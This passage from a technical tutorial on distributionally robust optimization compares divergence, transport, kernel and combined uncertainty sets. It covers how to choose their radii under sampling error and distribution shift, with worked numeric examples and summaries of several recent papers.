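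This extends the protection of a support-preserving set from the sample's support to the population's, but no further. In the example, inputs above 4.5 remain uncovered no matter how large the sample is.

### Why slight noise breaks the guarantee

Even a very small shift can put a distribution outside a KL ball of any finite radius, because two continuous distributions that differ only by a tiny displacement can have infinite KL divergence. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) considers training data with measurement noise, where the points come from a slightly different population than the one that matters. A KL ball that protects well against sampling error can then severely underestimate the loss.

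Suppose a sensor recorded every training input 0.1 too low, so inputs that are uniform between 0.6 and 4.6 were recorded as lying between 0.5 and 4.5. Deployment uses an accurate sensor. A model with loss 0 up to x = 4.5 and loss 100 above it has an average deployment loss of 2.5, since 2.5% of the true inputs lie above 4.5. All its training losses are 0, so every reweighting of the sample gives an average loss of 0.

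Distributions in a standard reverse KL ball of radius 0.01 can put about 1% of their probability on unseen inputs. This gives a robust loss of about 1.0, well below 2.5. Collecting more data with the same faulty sensor changes neither figure.

If the loss changes by at most L per unit of x, an error of 0.1 in every input changes the mean loss by at most 0.1 · L. The guarantee is therefore fragile mainly where the loss rises steeply, as it can near a classifier's decision boundary. Bennouna and Van Parys point out that sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n but noise in the inputs does not, so noise matters most when data is abundant. Their remedy combines a KL set with a Lévy-Prokhorov set.

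### The containment radius of a transport ball

A transport ball can contain a continuous population, but with many features it needs a large radius. The reason is geometric. Suppose the population is uniform over a cube with d features, each between 0 and 1. Balls of radius t around n sample points have a total volume of at most n · V · tᵈ, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. At least a share 1 − n · V · tᵈ of the population therefore lies further than t from every sample point. Adding this up over all t gives a lower limit on the order-1 Wasserstein distance between any n points and the population:

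d/(d + 1) · (n · V)^(−1/d)

The table compares this limit with the radius at which an MMD ball with a Gaussian kernel contains the population with 95% probability.

| Ball | Radius at n = 10,000 | Radius at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Order-1 Wasserstein, 3 features | At least 0.022 | At least 0.0047 |
| Order-1 Wasserstein, 10 features | At least 0.33 | At least 0.21 |
| Order-1 Wasserstein, 100 features | At least 2.25 | At least 2.15 |
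| MMD, any number of features | 0.044 | 0.0044 |

With ten features, halving the Wasserstein radius takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data. With 100 features, two random points in the unit cube are typically about 4.1 apart, so a radius of 2.25 lets every point move more than half that distance. A ball that large includes many distributions that nobody is worried about.

### Transport guarantees without containment

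As with divergences, a bound on the loss can hold at a much smaller radius than containment needs. If the loss is a weighted sum of the features, with weight vector w, its mean on the sample differs from its mean on the population by at most the length of w times the distance between the two average inputs. The robust loss adds r times the length of w, so r only has to exceed that distance. In the cube with ten features and 10,000 points, containment needs a radius of at least 0.33, while a radius of about 0.012 is enough to bound all such losses at once 95% of the time.

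Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, trace how later work generalised this idea. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved in 2019 that a radius of order n^(−1/2) suffices for structured classes such as linear models. In 2023, Gao obtained finite-sample guarantees for Wasserstein balls that do not worsen with the number of features. These guarantees rely on a limit to the localized Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses in a class can match random noise. In the same year, Azizian and colleagues proved bounds that also do not worsen with the number of features. Their bounds allow a radius that does not shrink as the sample grows, which makes them relevant to distribution shifts. Instead of measuring the distance between the sample and the population, Azizian and colleagues use the dual formula for the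 robust loss, which involves only the models' losses.

Two papers from 2026 continue in this direction. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, hold the radius fixed and compare the lowest robust loss that training can reach on the sample with the lowest on the population. If no loss exceeds β, the probability that the first is too low by at least 2Dₙ + ε is at most

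exp(−2ε²n/β²)

Here Dₙ measures the complexity of the models' losses and tends to 0 under suitable conditions. With β = 1, n = 10,000 and a 5% failure probability, ε is 0.012. The proof also requires the loss to change by at most a fixed amount per unit of change in the input. The proof covers the usual adversarial attacks, which keep every input within a fixed distance of its starting point, and softer versions in which an input can move further but incurs a penalty.

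The other is the paper by Li and colleagues, which bounds the loss at deployment directly. It also gives a sampling error of order n^(−1/2) if the inputs lie in a bounded range.

These results all place conditions on the models instead of the radius. A small transport ball can therefore certify a linear model on data with 100 features, but the certificate for a very flexible network may be too loose to use.

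### The containment radius of a kernel ball

For a kernel ball, Staib and Jegelka give a containment radius that does not depend on the number of features. If k(x, x) is at most M at every input, the sample's MMD from the population is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

2√(M/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

With n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.020 + 0.024, or about 0.044. (For other values of M, the second term also needs a factor of √M, because multiplying a kernel by M multiplies every MMD by √M.)

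The population is then very likely to be in the ball, so the bound holds for every model, however training selected it. But even a small radius can make the robust loss large. With a Gaussian kernel, a radius of 0.044 lets at least 3.1% of the probability move to any allowed input. If one such input has a loss of 1000, the robust loss is at least about 31, even though the ball was meant only to cover sampling error.

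### A radius for sampling error and a radius for shift

The next table shows how the two kinds of radius differ. The population gives probability 1/4 to each of x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first two columns of numbers show the approximate radius at which the uncertainty set contains the population with 95% probability. The last column shows the distance from the population to shift A, in which half the inputs are at x = 4.

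| Ball | Sampling error, n = 10,000 | Sampling error, n = 1,000,000 | Shift A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson chi-square | 0.0008 | 0.000008 | 0.333 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.044 | 0.0044 | 0.266 |
| Order-1 Wasserstein | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

A radius that shrinks as the data grows suits someone who expects no shift. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the robust problem then turns into the ordinary one as data accumulates. The more data someone collects, the less such a radius protects them against a shift. But Van Parys notes that with a fixed radius, if no shift occurs, the trained model need not approach the best one for the population, even with unlimited data.

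When there is both sampling error and distribution shift, the radii for the two can be added if the distance is Wasserstein or MMD. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the sample to the deployment distribution is at most the distance from the sample to the population plus the distance from the population to the deployment distribution. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.52 thus covers the sampling error in the table and a shift of size 0.5. KL and chi-square divergences do not obey the triangle inequality, so their radii cannot be added this way.

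For the cube with ten features, the sum would be at least 0.83. With the fixed-radius results, we can instead keep the radius at 0.5 and allow for sampling error by adding a small margin to the loss.

### The cost of a radius that is too large or too small

Li and colleagues show what happens when the radius does not match the shift. Suppose that the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance and the deployment distribution is at order-1 Wasserstein distance s from the population. Their bound on the trained model's excess loss at deployment has three parts:

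L · max(0, s − r) + a penalty that grows with r + a term that does not depend on r

For ordinary training, the first part is L · s and the penalty is zero. With L = 1 and s = 0.5, a radius of 0.2 reduces the first part from 0.5 to 0.3, and a radius of 0.5 removes it. A larger radius only adds to the penalty. A radius of 0.5 may itself be too large, since the penalty may outweigh the gain.

The formula requires s, which can't be determined from the training sample. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible without further information. They therefore compare how DRO and robust satisficing can use partial information. In robust satisficing, the user sets an acceptable loss τ instead of a radius. The method then looks for the model whose expected loss rises above τ most slowly as the distribution moves away from the sample.

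If the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, their analysis favours DRO, because the radius can be set to that size. If the direction is known but the size is seriously underestimated, robust satisficing can have the better bound. The theory compares upper bounds, so actual losses may rank differently, but simulations of a seller with two products supported it. In a stock-planning problem with rising demand, robust satisficing cost less when early orders were cheap and the planner greatly underestimated the increase. DRO did better when early orders were expensive and the planner overestimated the increase.

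### Calibration on past shifts and held-out domains

Earlier shifts give the most direct evidence about s. Someone with data from several years or hospitals can measure the distance between each pair of datasets and set the radius near the largest value. If inputs moved by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in three earlier sensor replacements, an order-1 Wasserstein radius of 0.5 covers a repeat of any of them. That radius also covers shift B, but not shift C.

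These measurements contain sampling error too. In the cube with ten features, two samples of 10,000 points from the same population are on average at least 0.33 apart. The distance between two random halves of one year's data gives a baseline. The KL divergence between two continuous samples is infinite even without a shift, so calibrating it requires estimated densities or the performance of trained models.

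Duchi and Namkoong regard the right choice of divergence and radius as an open theoretical problem. As a heuristic, they recommend choosing by performance on validation sets that differ systematically, for instance by label or by the size of the loss, so that variation within the data stands in for future shifts. An extra dataset from a group on which models do badly can serve the same purpose. A random split would not work, because its parts all come from the same population and would tend to favour a radius suited to sampling error.

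With data from several hospitals, the procedure could be:

1. Leave out one hospital and train on the others at each of several radii.
2. Record the robust loss and the actual loss on the hospital left out.
3. Repeat this for every hospital.
4. Choose the radius with the lowest average or worst loss on the hospitals left out.

Someone who needs a bound rather than the best performance would instead use the last step to pick the smallest radius at which the robust loss was at least as high as the actual loss in every case. This radius can be much larger. Neither rule shows that the ball contains the shift, because the robust loss can match or exceed the actual loss by coincidence.

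The number of past shifts also limits the guarantee that calibration can give. If the next shift is drawn in the same way as the earlier ones, the probability that it exceeds the largest of five is 1/6. Reducing that to 5% takes 19 past shifts, and few organisations have records of so many. Even then, the calculation doesn't cover a new kind of shift. For example, records of 19 sensor replacements can't show how far the inputs will move when a clinic for adults starts to admit children.

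## Combine sets when neither family covers the shift

Deployment can change both how often inputs occur and their values. Suppose shift A raises the share of inputs at x = 4 to one half, and a worn sensor then adds 0.5 to every reading, as in shift B. The combined shift, E, puts probability 1/6 on each of x = 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and 1/2 on x = 4.5. The four-point model's mean loss under E is 3.5.

None of these inputs is in the sample, so the KL divergence of E is infinite. A transport ball can contain E, but its radius must be large enough to cover the change in proportions, and a radius that large also allows other movements.

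| Set around the sample | Smallest radius that contains E | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball | None | |
| Total variation ball | 1 | Every distribution |
| Order-1 transport ball | 1.0 | Every input moved by 1.0 |
| Order-infinity transport ball | 1.5 | Every input moved by 1.5 |

The problem grows with the distance between the training points, as it did with the clinic's rural and urban patients. If the points were at 100, 200, 300 and 400, covering the same two changes would require an order-1 radius of 50.5, with only 0.5 of that due to the sensor.

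### Reweight, then move

A two-stage set gives each change its own budget. To reach a member of the set:

1. Reweight the sample within a KL radius of 0.144, just large enough for shift A.
2. Move each bit of probability by at most 0.5.

This set contains E. Every member stays within 0.5 of the training points, so the set excludes C and D.

For the four-point model, the worst reweighting gives a mean loss of about 3.09 and the movement adds 0.5, so the robust loss is 3.59. The order-1 ball of radius 1.0 gives a slightly lower 3.5, because this model's loss rises at the same rate everywhere. For other models, the ball's larger transport budget can make the robust loss much higher. A model with loss 0 below x = 4.75 and loss 10 from there on has loss 0 under E and robust loss 0 over the two-stage set. In the order-1 ball, the adversary can move about 64% of the probability to x = 4.75, so the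 robust loss is 6.4.

As with a transport ball, a model that merely fits the training points no longer gets a robust loss of 0 automatically.

The order of the stages doesn't matter when every move has a fixed limit, because each bit of probability can keep its density ratio when it moves. The order does matter when the limit applies to the average move. Suppose the order-1 transport budget is 0.1. If movement comes last, at most 1% of the probability can move 10 units, from x = 4 to x = 14. If movement comes first, the same 1% can move there, and reweighting within a KL radius of 0.144 can then raise its share to about 10%.

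Anyone who uses a two-stage set has to justify two radii and the order of the stages. Past data can help if they show each change separately, for example if the sensor was recalibrated in a month when the mix of patients was stable.

### Separate budgets for noise, corruption and sampling error

Bennouna and Van Parys designed their set for training data with three flaws: the sample is finite, every recorded input may be slightly wrong, and a small share of the records may be worthless. The set has a parameter for each flaw. They are a limit e on small movements, a share α that may move any distance, and a reverse KL radius r. Bennouna and Van Parys prove that the following steps give the exact robust loss:

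1. Move every training point to the worst input within e.
2. Take a share α of the probability from the points with the lowest losses and put it on the worst allowed input.
3. Find the worst reweighting of the result within the reverse KL radius r.

The worst-case distribution therefore has probability only on the moved training points and on one other input, the worst in the allowed range. The next table shows the steps applied to the four-point model with e = 0.5. The radius of 0.131 is just large enough for the reverse KL set to include shift A.

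| α | r | Robust loss, inputs end at 10 | Robust loss, inputs end at 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 3.85 | 102.85 |
| 0 | 0.131 | 3.94 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 0.131 | 5.36 | 317 |

All four rows allow the same small movements. The third row's set contains E, but it also reaches x = 1000, even though α is 0. Reverse KL has a finite recession slope, so at this radius it lets 12% of the probability move to any allowed input. If ordinary KL with a radius of 0.131 replaced it, the robust loss would be about 3.56 for either range.

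In the last row, reweighting raises the share at the worst input from 10% to 31%. So an engineer who sets α to 0.1, expecting at most a tenth of deployment inputs to be of a new kind, trains against three times as many. To keep the share at 10%, one can reweight with ordinary KL first and then apply the Lévy-Prokhorov stage, which combines e and α.

Bennouna and Van Parys put the movements first because they assume that the errors entered after sampling. Getting from the recorded data back to the population then means undoing the recording errors before the sampling error. When the errors corrupt the source before sampling, Bennouna and Van Parys reverse the order and reweight first. Their guarantee is then weaker because it covers one fixed model and holds only as the sample grows. Reweighting also comes first when a sensor is worn at deployment, because one has to correct for sampling error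 to get from the sample to the population, and then for the movement to get from the population to deployment.

### Smoothing a divergence

Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study a similar construction for any divergence. For each new distribution, they take the smallest divergence to it from any distribution within a Wasserstein or Lévy-Prokhorov distance ε of the sample. The resulting ball contains every distribution that can be reached by moving the sample slightly and then reweighting it. Their main case again uses reverse KL.

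They add the movement because a reverse KL ball can fail badly for a class of models. With a population spread uniformly from −1 to 1, they construct a continuous loss for which, at any given radius and whatever the sample, some model in the class has a higher population loss than robust loss. Smoothing repairs this. If ε is the Lévy-Prokhorov smoothing distance, the probability of such a failure anywhere in the class is at most

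(8/ε)ᶜ · exp(−rn)

where C is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the range of inputs. The complexity of the models does not appear in this bound, but that of the input space does. With one feature between 0 and 5, ε = 0.5 and 10,000 training points, a reverse KL radius of 0.0031 keeps the bound below 5%. With ten features between 0 and 1, C is at least 411,000, and the radius would have to be about 114. A reverse KL ball of that radius lets almost all the probability go anywhere.

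The sets shrink towards the plain reverse KL ball as ε falls to 0, but a model's robust loss may not fall smoothly. For the model with loss 0 at the training points and 5 elsewhere, a reverse KL ball of radius 0.01 gives a robust loss of about 0.05. Any positive amount of Wasserstein smoothing raises it to 5. Liu, Van Parys and Lam expect the result to become very sensitive to ε when the class of losses is complex, so a user with a large network should try several values of ε.

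Restricting the set to the observed points is one way to avoid the worst allowed input, but it keeps the robust loss at or below the highest training loss. Liu, Van Parys and Lam prove that no method with this limit can have a failure probability that shrinks exponentially at a fixed rate for every population. Suppose a high-loss input has a tiny probability p. A sample of n points misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the robust loss is then too low. Since p can be arbitrarily small, the probability of missing the input can shrink more slowly than any chosen exponential rate.

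When Lévy-Prokhorov smoothing comes first, the restriction doesn't change the robust loss. The smoothing can put a little probability on the worst allowed input, so that input is already part of the centre when reweighting begins. Software that restricts only its reweighting stage may therefore still depend heavily on the allowed range of inputs.

### One budget for both changes

Two radii may be hard to set, so some constructions charge both changes to a single budget. The transport-regularised divergences that Birrell and Shen analyse use the smallest possible sum of two costs:

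distance(P, Q) = minimum over R of divergence(R, P) + transport cost(R, Q)

The sample P is first reweighted into R, which must stay on the training points, and transport then moves R to Q. New inputs can therefore enter only through transport, even if the divergence has a finite slope in its general definition. Liu, Van Parys and Lam consider a sum in the opposite order and point out that its ball is the union of the two-budget sets over every way of splitting the radius.

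For shift E, the KL cost is 0.144 and the cost of the movement, measured as squared distance, is 0.5² = 0.25. A total radius of 0.394 therefore suffices. With ordinary KL, the robust loss is

minimum over λ > 0 of λ · r + λ · ln[average of exp(mᵢ/λ)]

where mᵢ is the highest value over x of ℓ(x) − λ · (x − xᵢ)². For the four-point model this gives about 3.65. The worst-case distribution is close to the following:

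| Training point | Moves to | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 2.36 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 0.265 |
| 4 | 4.36 | 0.543 |

The adversary uses about 0.265 for reweighting and 0.129 for movement, whereas E requires 0.144 and 0.25. A user who is sure that no sensor drifts by more than 0.5 cannot set that limit with a single radius, because the ball also contains the distribution in which every input moves by 0.63.

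Blanchet and colleagues reach such combined sets by a different route. They attach a weight w to every training point, initially 1, and let transport change both the point and its weight. The objective becomes the average of w times the loss at the new point, subject to an average weight of 1. The cost function then determines the family of sets:

- If moving a point costs infinitely much and changing its weight has a finite cost, the result is a divergence ball. (For divergences with a finite slope, one also has to add the worst allowed input to the list of points, with weight 0.)
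- If changing a weight costs infinitely much, the result is a transport ball.
- If both costs are finite, the adversary can do both. The cost w · (x − xᵢ)² + w ln w − w + 1 gives the worst case in the table above.

This construction shows how the worst case changes each training point, so someone who knows the data can judge whether the changes are plausible. A hospital might accept that its oldest patients become twice as common but reject the accompanying change in their blood pressure.

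Combining the sets also requires choosing an exchange rate between the cost of moving inputs and the cost of reweighting data. In the example, moving every input by 0.5 has a cost of 0.25 if x is in metres. If x is in centimetres, the same move has a cost of 2,500, so a radius of 0.394 allows almost nothing but reweighting.

Birrell and Shen prove that, for classification, the lowest robust loss on the sample approaches the lowest on the population as the sample grows. Their bound on the failure probability includes a term exp(−2n(p_y − p₀)²) for each class, where p_y is the share of class y and p₀ is a smaller constant. With 10,000 training points and a class that makes up 1% of the data, this term is at least 0.135, its value when p₀ = 0. The bound therefore cannot give 95% confidence with this much data when a class is that rare, which is often when a change in class proportions matters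 most.

### Experiments on robust overfitting

Networks trained on attacked images often get worse on attacked test images if training continues for too long. This is called robust overfitting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, attribute it partly to sampling error, which a transport ball on its own does not address efficiently. They combine a Wasserstein radius with a reverse KL radius γ. For each batch of images, their algorithm does the following:

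1. Change the pixels of each image to raise the loss, with a penalty for distance.
2. Adjust the penalty so that the average distance fits the budget.
3. Find the worst weights for the changed images within the radius γ.
4. Update the network on the weighted loss.

The theoretical set can put probability on any allowed input because it uses reverse KL. The algorithm gives weight only to the changed images, so its set is smaller.

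They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 200 passes through the data with γ = 0.1. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training set and method | Unattacked images | Under attack, best pass | Under attack, last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 84.80 | 52.91 | 45.16 |
| CIFAR-10, transport only | 83.87 | 53.23 | 46.60 |
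| CIFAR-10, KL and Lévy-Prokhorov | 83.95 | 51.23 | 47.32 |
| CIFAR-10, KL and transport | 83.34 | 51.95 | 48.58 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 57.42 | 29.37 | 21.87 |
| CIFAR-100, transport only | 56.20 | 29.35 | 22.07 |
| CIFAR-100, KL and Lévy-Prokhorov | 56.69 | 28.35 | 21.15 |
| CIFAR-100, KL and transport | 56.71 | 28.95 | 23.09 |

The combined set lost less accuracy between its best pass and its last than any other method, and it ended with the highest accuracy under attack. Under a stronger collection of attacks on CIFAR-10, its final accuracy was 44.06%, compared with 42.81% for transport alone. But transport alone was more accurate at its best pass on both datasets, and also on a larger network, where it reached 55.82% against 53.87%. Someone who can stop training at the best pass may therefore gain nothing from the extra KL stage.

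A larger γ reduced overfitting further but lowered accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, from 84.8% at γ = 0 to 80.4% at γ = 0.2.

The paper's guarantee cannot explain these gains. It contains a covering number like the one in the bound for smoothed divergences. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and γ = 0.1, the guarantee is informative only if there is a set of about 900 images such that every possible input is within four grey levels of one of them at every pixel. The training photographs alone are far too varied for that. Even if real images vary in fewer directions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10, as Liu, Wang and colleagues argue, covering 26 dimensions this finely takes far more than 900 images.

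The experiments also provide little evidence about shifts such as E. The test images come from the same classes in the same proportions as the training images, so the experiments don't test the reweighting stage on a change in the mix.

### Smoothed and learned centres

Another way to reach unseen inputs with KL is to change the centre of the ball, either by replacing each training point with a small cloud of nearby inputs or by fitting a generative model, a program that produces new data similar to the training data. A KL ball around the new centre can contain any suitable reweighting of the points in the clouds or the data the model generates.

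The choice of noise then replaces the choice of a transport cost, because the shape of the noise distribution determines which distant inputs fall within a given radius. Suppose we add normal noise with standard deviation 1 to the four-point sample and to each shift. The KL divergence is then at most 0.125 for B and about 1.6 for C, but about 49,600 for D, because a normal distribution gives almost no probability to distant inputs. With noise from a Cauchy distribution of scale 1, which has much heavier tails, D's divergence is at most 1.24. A radius of 2 would therefore exclude D with normal noise and include it with Cauchy noise.

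The direction of the divergence matters just as much. With normal noise and reverse KL, C and D both have a divergence of about 0.105, the same as without noise. Liu, Van Parys and Lam discuss this noisy form of reverse KL, which has its own sampling guarantee.

A KL ball centred on a generator inherits the generator's errors. If the generator never produces the digit 7, no distribution in the ball contains sevens, even if the training data has hundreds. If 1% of the generator's images have the wrong label, a KL radius of 0.144 lets the adversary raise that share to about 10%. Robust training gives more weight to high-loss examples, so it will tend to emphasise these mislabelled images. The user therefore has to show that the generator is accurate on rare and difficult inputs, where checks of average quality reveal little.

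### Sinkhorn sets

Sinkhorn sets combine transport with KL in a single distance, which adds a penalty of ε times a KL divergence to the usual transport cost. The KL term compares the transport plan with one that sends every training point to destinations drawn from a fixed reference distribution. In the form that Blanchet and colleagues give, the set amounts to this:

1. Turn each training point xᵢ into a cloud, whose density relative to the reference distribution is proportional to exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/ε).
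2. Reweight the inputs within each cloud, subject to a limit on the average KL divergence.
3. Keep the total probability of each cloud equal to that of its training point.

Distributions in the set can put probability only where the reference distribution does. If the reference is the sample, every member of the set is a reweighting of the sample. If the reference is uniform between 0 and 5, members can put probability on new inputs in that interval but not above 5. They also cannot put positive probability on any single input, so the set can include a smooth version of B but not B itself.

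Because each cloud keeps its total probability, a Sinkhorn set cannot raise one group's share by reweighting the training points. It has to move probability between regions through the tails of the clouds, so Shift E poses the same difficulty as it does for an ordinary transport ball. In the framework of Blanchet and colleagues, this limit comes from the constraint on the weights. A divergence ball requires the weights to average 1 over the whole sample, while a Sinkhorn set requires them to average 1 for each training point separately.

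A small Sinkhorn radius can leave the set empty. With squared distance, ε = 0.5 and a uniform reference between 0 and 5, the set around the four training points is empty until the radius reaches about 0.70. At that radius, its only member is a mixture of four bell curves with standard deviations of about 0.5. A radius of 0.1 would be sensible for an ordinary transport ball but gives an empty set here. The user has to justify the reference distribution and ε, and should subtract the minimum radius before treating the radius as a measure of shift.

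### Sets of generative models

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, by Wen and Yang, lets the adversary choose the generator instead of fixing one generative centre. The uncertainty set consists of the distributions that a family of generators can produce, with a limit on each generator's own training loss so that it still fits the training data reasonably well. Within that limit, the adversary adjusts the generator's parameters to raise the model's loss.

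The usual argument for such a limit is that it controls the reverse KL divergence. If the centre P has density p and the generator has density q, then

reverse KL = E_P[−ln q(X)] + E_P[ln p(X)]

The first term is the generator's average loss on data from P. Many generators minimize an upper bound on this term, which turns the equation into an inequality. The second term is a constant that depends only on P. For a population uniform between 0.5 and 4.5, it is −ln 4, or −1.39, so limiting the generator's loss also limits the divergence.

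For a finite sample, bounding the reverse KL divergence by "training loss plus a constant" gives no finite radius around the sample, because the constant must be infinite. A generator with a density gives probability 0 to each of the four training points, so its reverse KL divergence from the sample is infinite, even though its training loss can be finite.

Training loss may be a poor estimate of population loss, so the bound may not hold for the population. For example, a generator that places a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.001 at each of the four training points has an average loss of about −4.6 on those points and about 41,700 on the uniform population. It would pass any reasonable limit on training loss even though it has only memorised the sample. Measuring its loss on held-out data would reveal the problem.

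A limit on this loss also fails to distinguish nearby inputs from distant ones. For example, a generator might place a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5 at each training point. Moving a tenth of its probability to the area around x = 10 raises its average training loss by 0.105, and moving that tenth to the area around x = 1000 raises the loss by the same amount, because the moved probability adds no meaningful density at the training points in either case. A smooth version of E raises the loss by about 0.38, so a limit that admits it would also admit smooth versions of C and D.

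Only the family of generators can then exclude D. A network trained on photographs may be unable to produce wild inputs at any nearby parameter setting, which could make the set much more realistic than a total variation ball. But it may also be unable to produce images from the new camera or of the rare disease that the user fears. The user can check this by testing whether any generator in the family, within the allowed loss, produces convincing examples of those images.

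### Unlabelled deployment data

Unlabelled inputs from deployment can rule out many of the distributions in a set. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* (Frogner, Claici and colleagues, 2019) keeps only the distributions in a transport ball whose inputs match the unlabelled data. The adversary can then vary the labels but not the inputs. In the four-point example, where the loss depends only on x, unlabelled data from shift E would reduce the set to E and the robust loss to 3.5.

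When examples have labels, the distributions that remain in the set depend on how much a label change adds to the transport distance. Suppose half the training data are at x = 0 with label "healthy" and half at x = 1 with label "ill". In the unlabelled data, 30% of deployment inputs are at x = 0 and 70% are at x = 1. Suppose also that moving an input by one unit adds 1 to the distance and changing a label adds 2.

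At order 1, matching the inputs requires a radius of at least 0.2. At exactly that radius, the only matching distribution is the one in which a fifth of the data moves from x = 0 to x = 1 and keeps the label "healthy". If everyone at x = 1 is still ill, reaching the deployment distribution also requires changing the label of that fifth, which takes a radius of 0.2 · (1 + 2) = 0.6. A radius just large enough to match the inputs would therefore exclude the familiar case in which p(y | x) stays the same.

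Unlabelled data thus determine where the inputs lie, but not the label cost or the radius. The user also has to justify treating the data as representative. If they come from the first week at a new hospital, an uncertainty set that matches them exactly will exclude the patients who arrive in winter.

### Causal knowledge in the transport cost

A transport cost can also reflect how features depend on one another. Suppose a clinic sets a drug's dose at twice the patient's weight, in suitable units, plus a small individual adjustment. If patients become 1 unit heavier, their doses rise by 2. Under an ordinary Euclidean cost, this is a movement of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, so an order-infinity ball needs at least that radius to contain it. That ball also contains a shift in which every dose changes by 2.24 but no weights change, which may never happen.

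A causal cost instead measures changes in the underlying causes, which here are the weight and the individual adjustment. The heavier patients are now at a distance of 1, because only their weight changed directly and the dose changed as a result. An unexplained change of 2.24 in the dose still gives a distance of 2.24, so a ball of radius 1 contains the first shift and excludes the second.

This gain requires the equation linking weight to dose to hold at the new hospital too. If that hospital uses a different dosing rule, doses change without any change in weight, and the causal ball treats the actual shift as distant. The gain also depends on having the direction of cause and effect right. In a linear model with normal noise, data on two features fit equally well whichever feature is the cause, so the training sample cannot confirm the direction. The user needs outside evidence, such as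 the clinic's dosing protocol or an experiment.

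## Test the chosen set on real shifts

The choice of a set, a radius and a transport cost rests on an argument about what might happen, and data from a past shift can test that argument. The test needs training data from before the shift and labelled data from after it, and the labels can take a while to arrive. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes an e-commerce company whose model predicted which customers would leave. The company had to wait months to learn who had left, and only then found that the model did much worse on customers who had joined after a marketing campaign.

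Someone without data from a past shift can imitate one by splitting the training data. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* splits tables by properties such as how much information the features carry about the label. The parts differed from each other much more than the parts of random splits did, and often gave a more realistic test.

### Four steps

1. Compute the worst-case distribution for the trained model.
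2. Look at the points it favours and at any inputs it creates.
3. Compare it with the data from the real shift.
4. Compare the model's loss on those data with that of an ordinary model of the same type, tuned with as many trials and the same validation data.

*DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library that can be used for the first step. It offers 14 kinds of robust training, including divergence, Wasserstein, kernel and combined sets. For linear models, it can generate the worst-case distribution in a divergence or Wasserstein set. The user should check whether labels have changed in that distribution. The paper states that setting the label cost κ to 0 forbids label changes, but in its printed cost formula, κ = 0 would remove the penalty for them.

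The worst case can also cover groups instead of single points. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Mittal and colleagues (2024) look for the subpopulation of a given size on which a model does worst. The user chooses the attributes that define the subpopulation, such as age and region. A single mislabelled record then has little influence, because the method uses the expected loss of people with similar attributes.

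Suppose the four-point model's data have already undergone shift A, which raised the share of x = 4 to one half. Over a Pearson chi-square ball of radius 0.333, the worst case puts weights of 0.06, 0.19, 0.31 and 0.44 on the four points. Its order-1 Wasserstein distance from A is 0.26, compared with 0.5 for the training sample, so the worst case is a shift roughly toward A. Over an order-2 transport ball of radius 0.5, the worst case is shift B, which moves every input up by 0.5. B is also 0.5 from A, so it is no closer to the real shift than the training sample is. The robust loss over that ball still equals the model's loss under A, 3.0.

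Such distances are hard to estimate with many features, but the accuracy of models trained on different distributions can be used instead. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong took logistic regressions trained on different US states and evaluated them on the worst-case distribution of a robust model trained on California. If that distribution resembled a real state, that state's model should do well on it. Namkoong found that the worst-case distribution did not match the real targets, and even the California model had low accuracy on it.

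The fourth step can be slow, because some robust methods take much longer to train than others. With 10,000 examples, one fit with an MMD set took over two hours before Liu and colleagues sped it up, and 31 seconds afterwards. Trying 200 settings would have taken more than 400 hours and now takes under two. Without such a speedup, a researcher may try 200 settings of the ordinary model but only five of the robust one, which makes the comparison unfair.

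### Changed inputs or a changed relation

Loss may rise at deployment because the inputs differ or because the relation between inputs and labels differs. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) separate these causes using a distribution S over inputs common to training and deployment. If p and q are the input densities in training and at deployment, the density of S is proportional to p · q/(p + q), which is 0 wherever p or q is 0.

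Take a clinic that starts to admit children:

| Patients | Share in training | Share now | Share in S | Error in training | Error now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 50 | 80% | 40% | 67% | 10% | 10% |
| Adults over 50 | 20% | 40% | 33% | 20% | 30% |
| Children | 0% | 20% | 0% | None seen | 50% |

The overall error rate rises from 12% to 26%, and the method splits the rise into three parts:

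- Moving from the training inputs to S, with the old error rates, adds 1.3 points.
- Replacing the old error rates with the new ones on S adds 3.3 points.
- Moving from S to the deployment inputs, with the new error rates, adds 9.3 points.

Reweighting the training data can address the 1.3 points. Addressing the 3.3 points requires new labels, or features that explain why the relation changed. Of the 9.3 points, 6 come from the children and the rest from the larger share of older adults. No reweighting of the training data can represent the children.

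One trains a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. With samples of equal size, each training example gets a weight proportional to its estimated probability of coming from deployment, and each deployment example gets a weight proportional to its estimated probability of coming from training. The weighted losses then estimate the losses on S. The split applies only to the model that produced the losses, and it may be different for another model.

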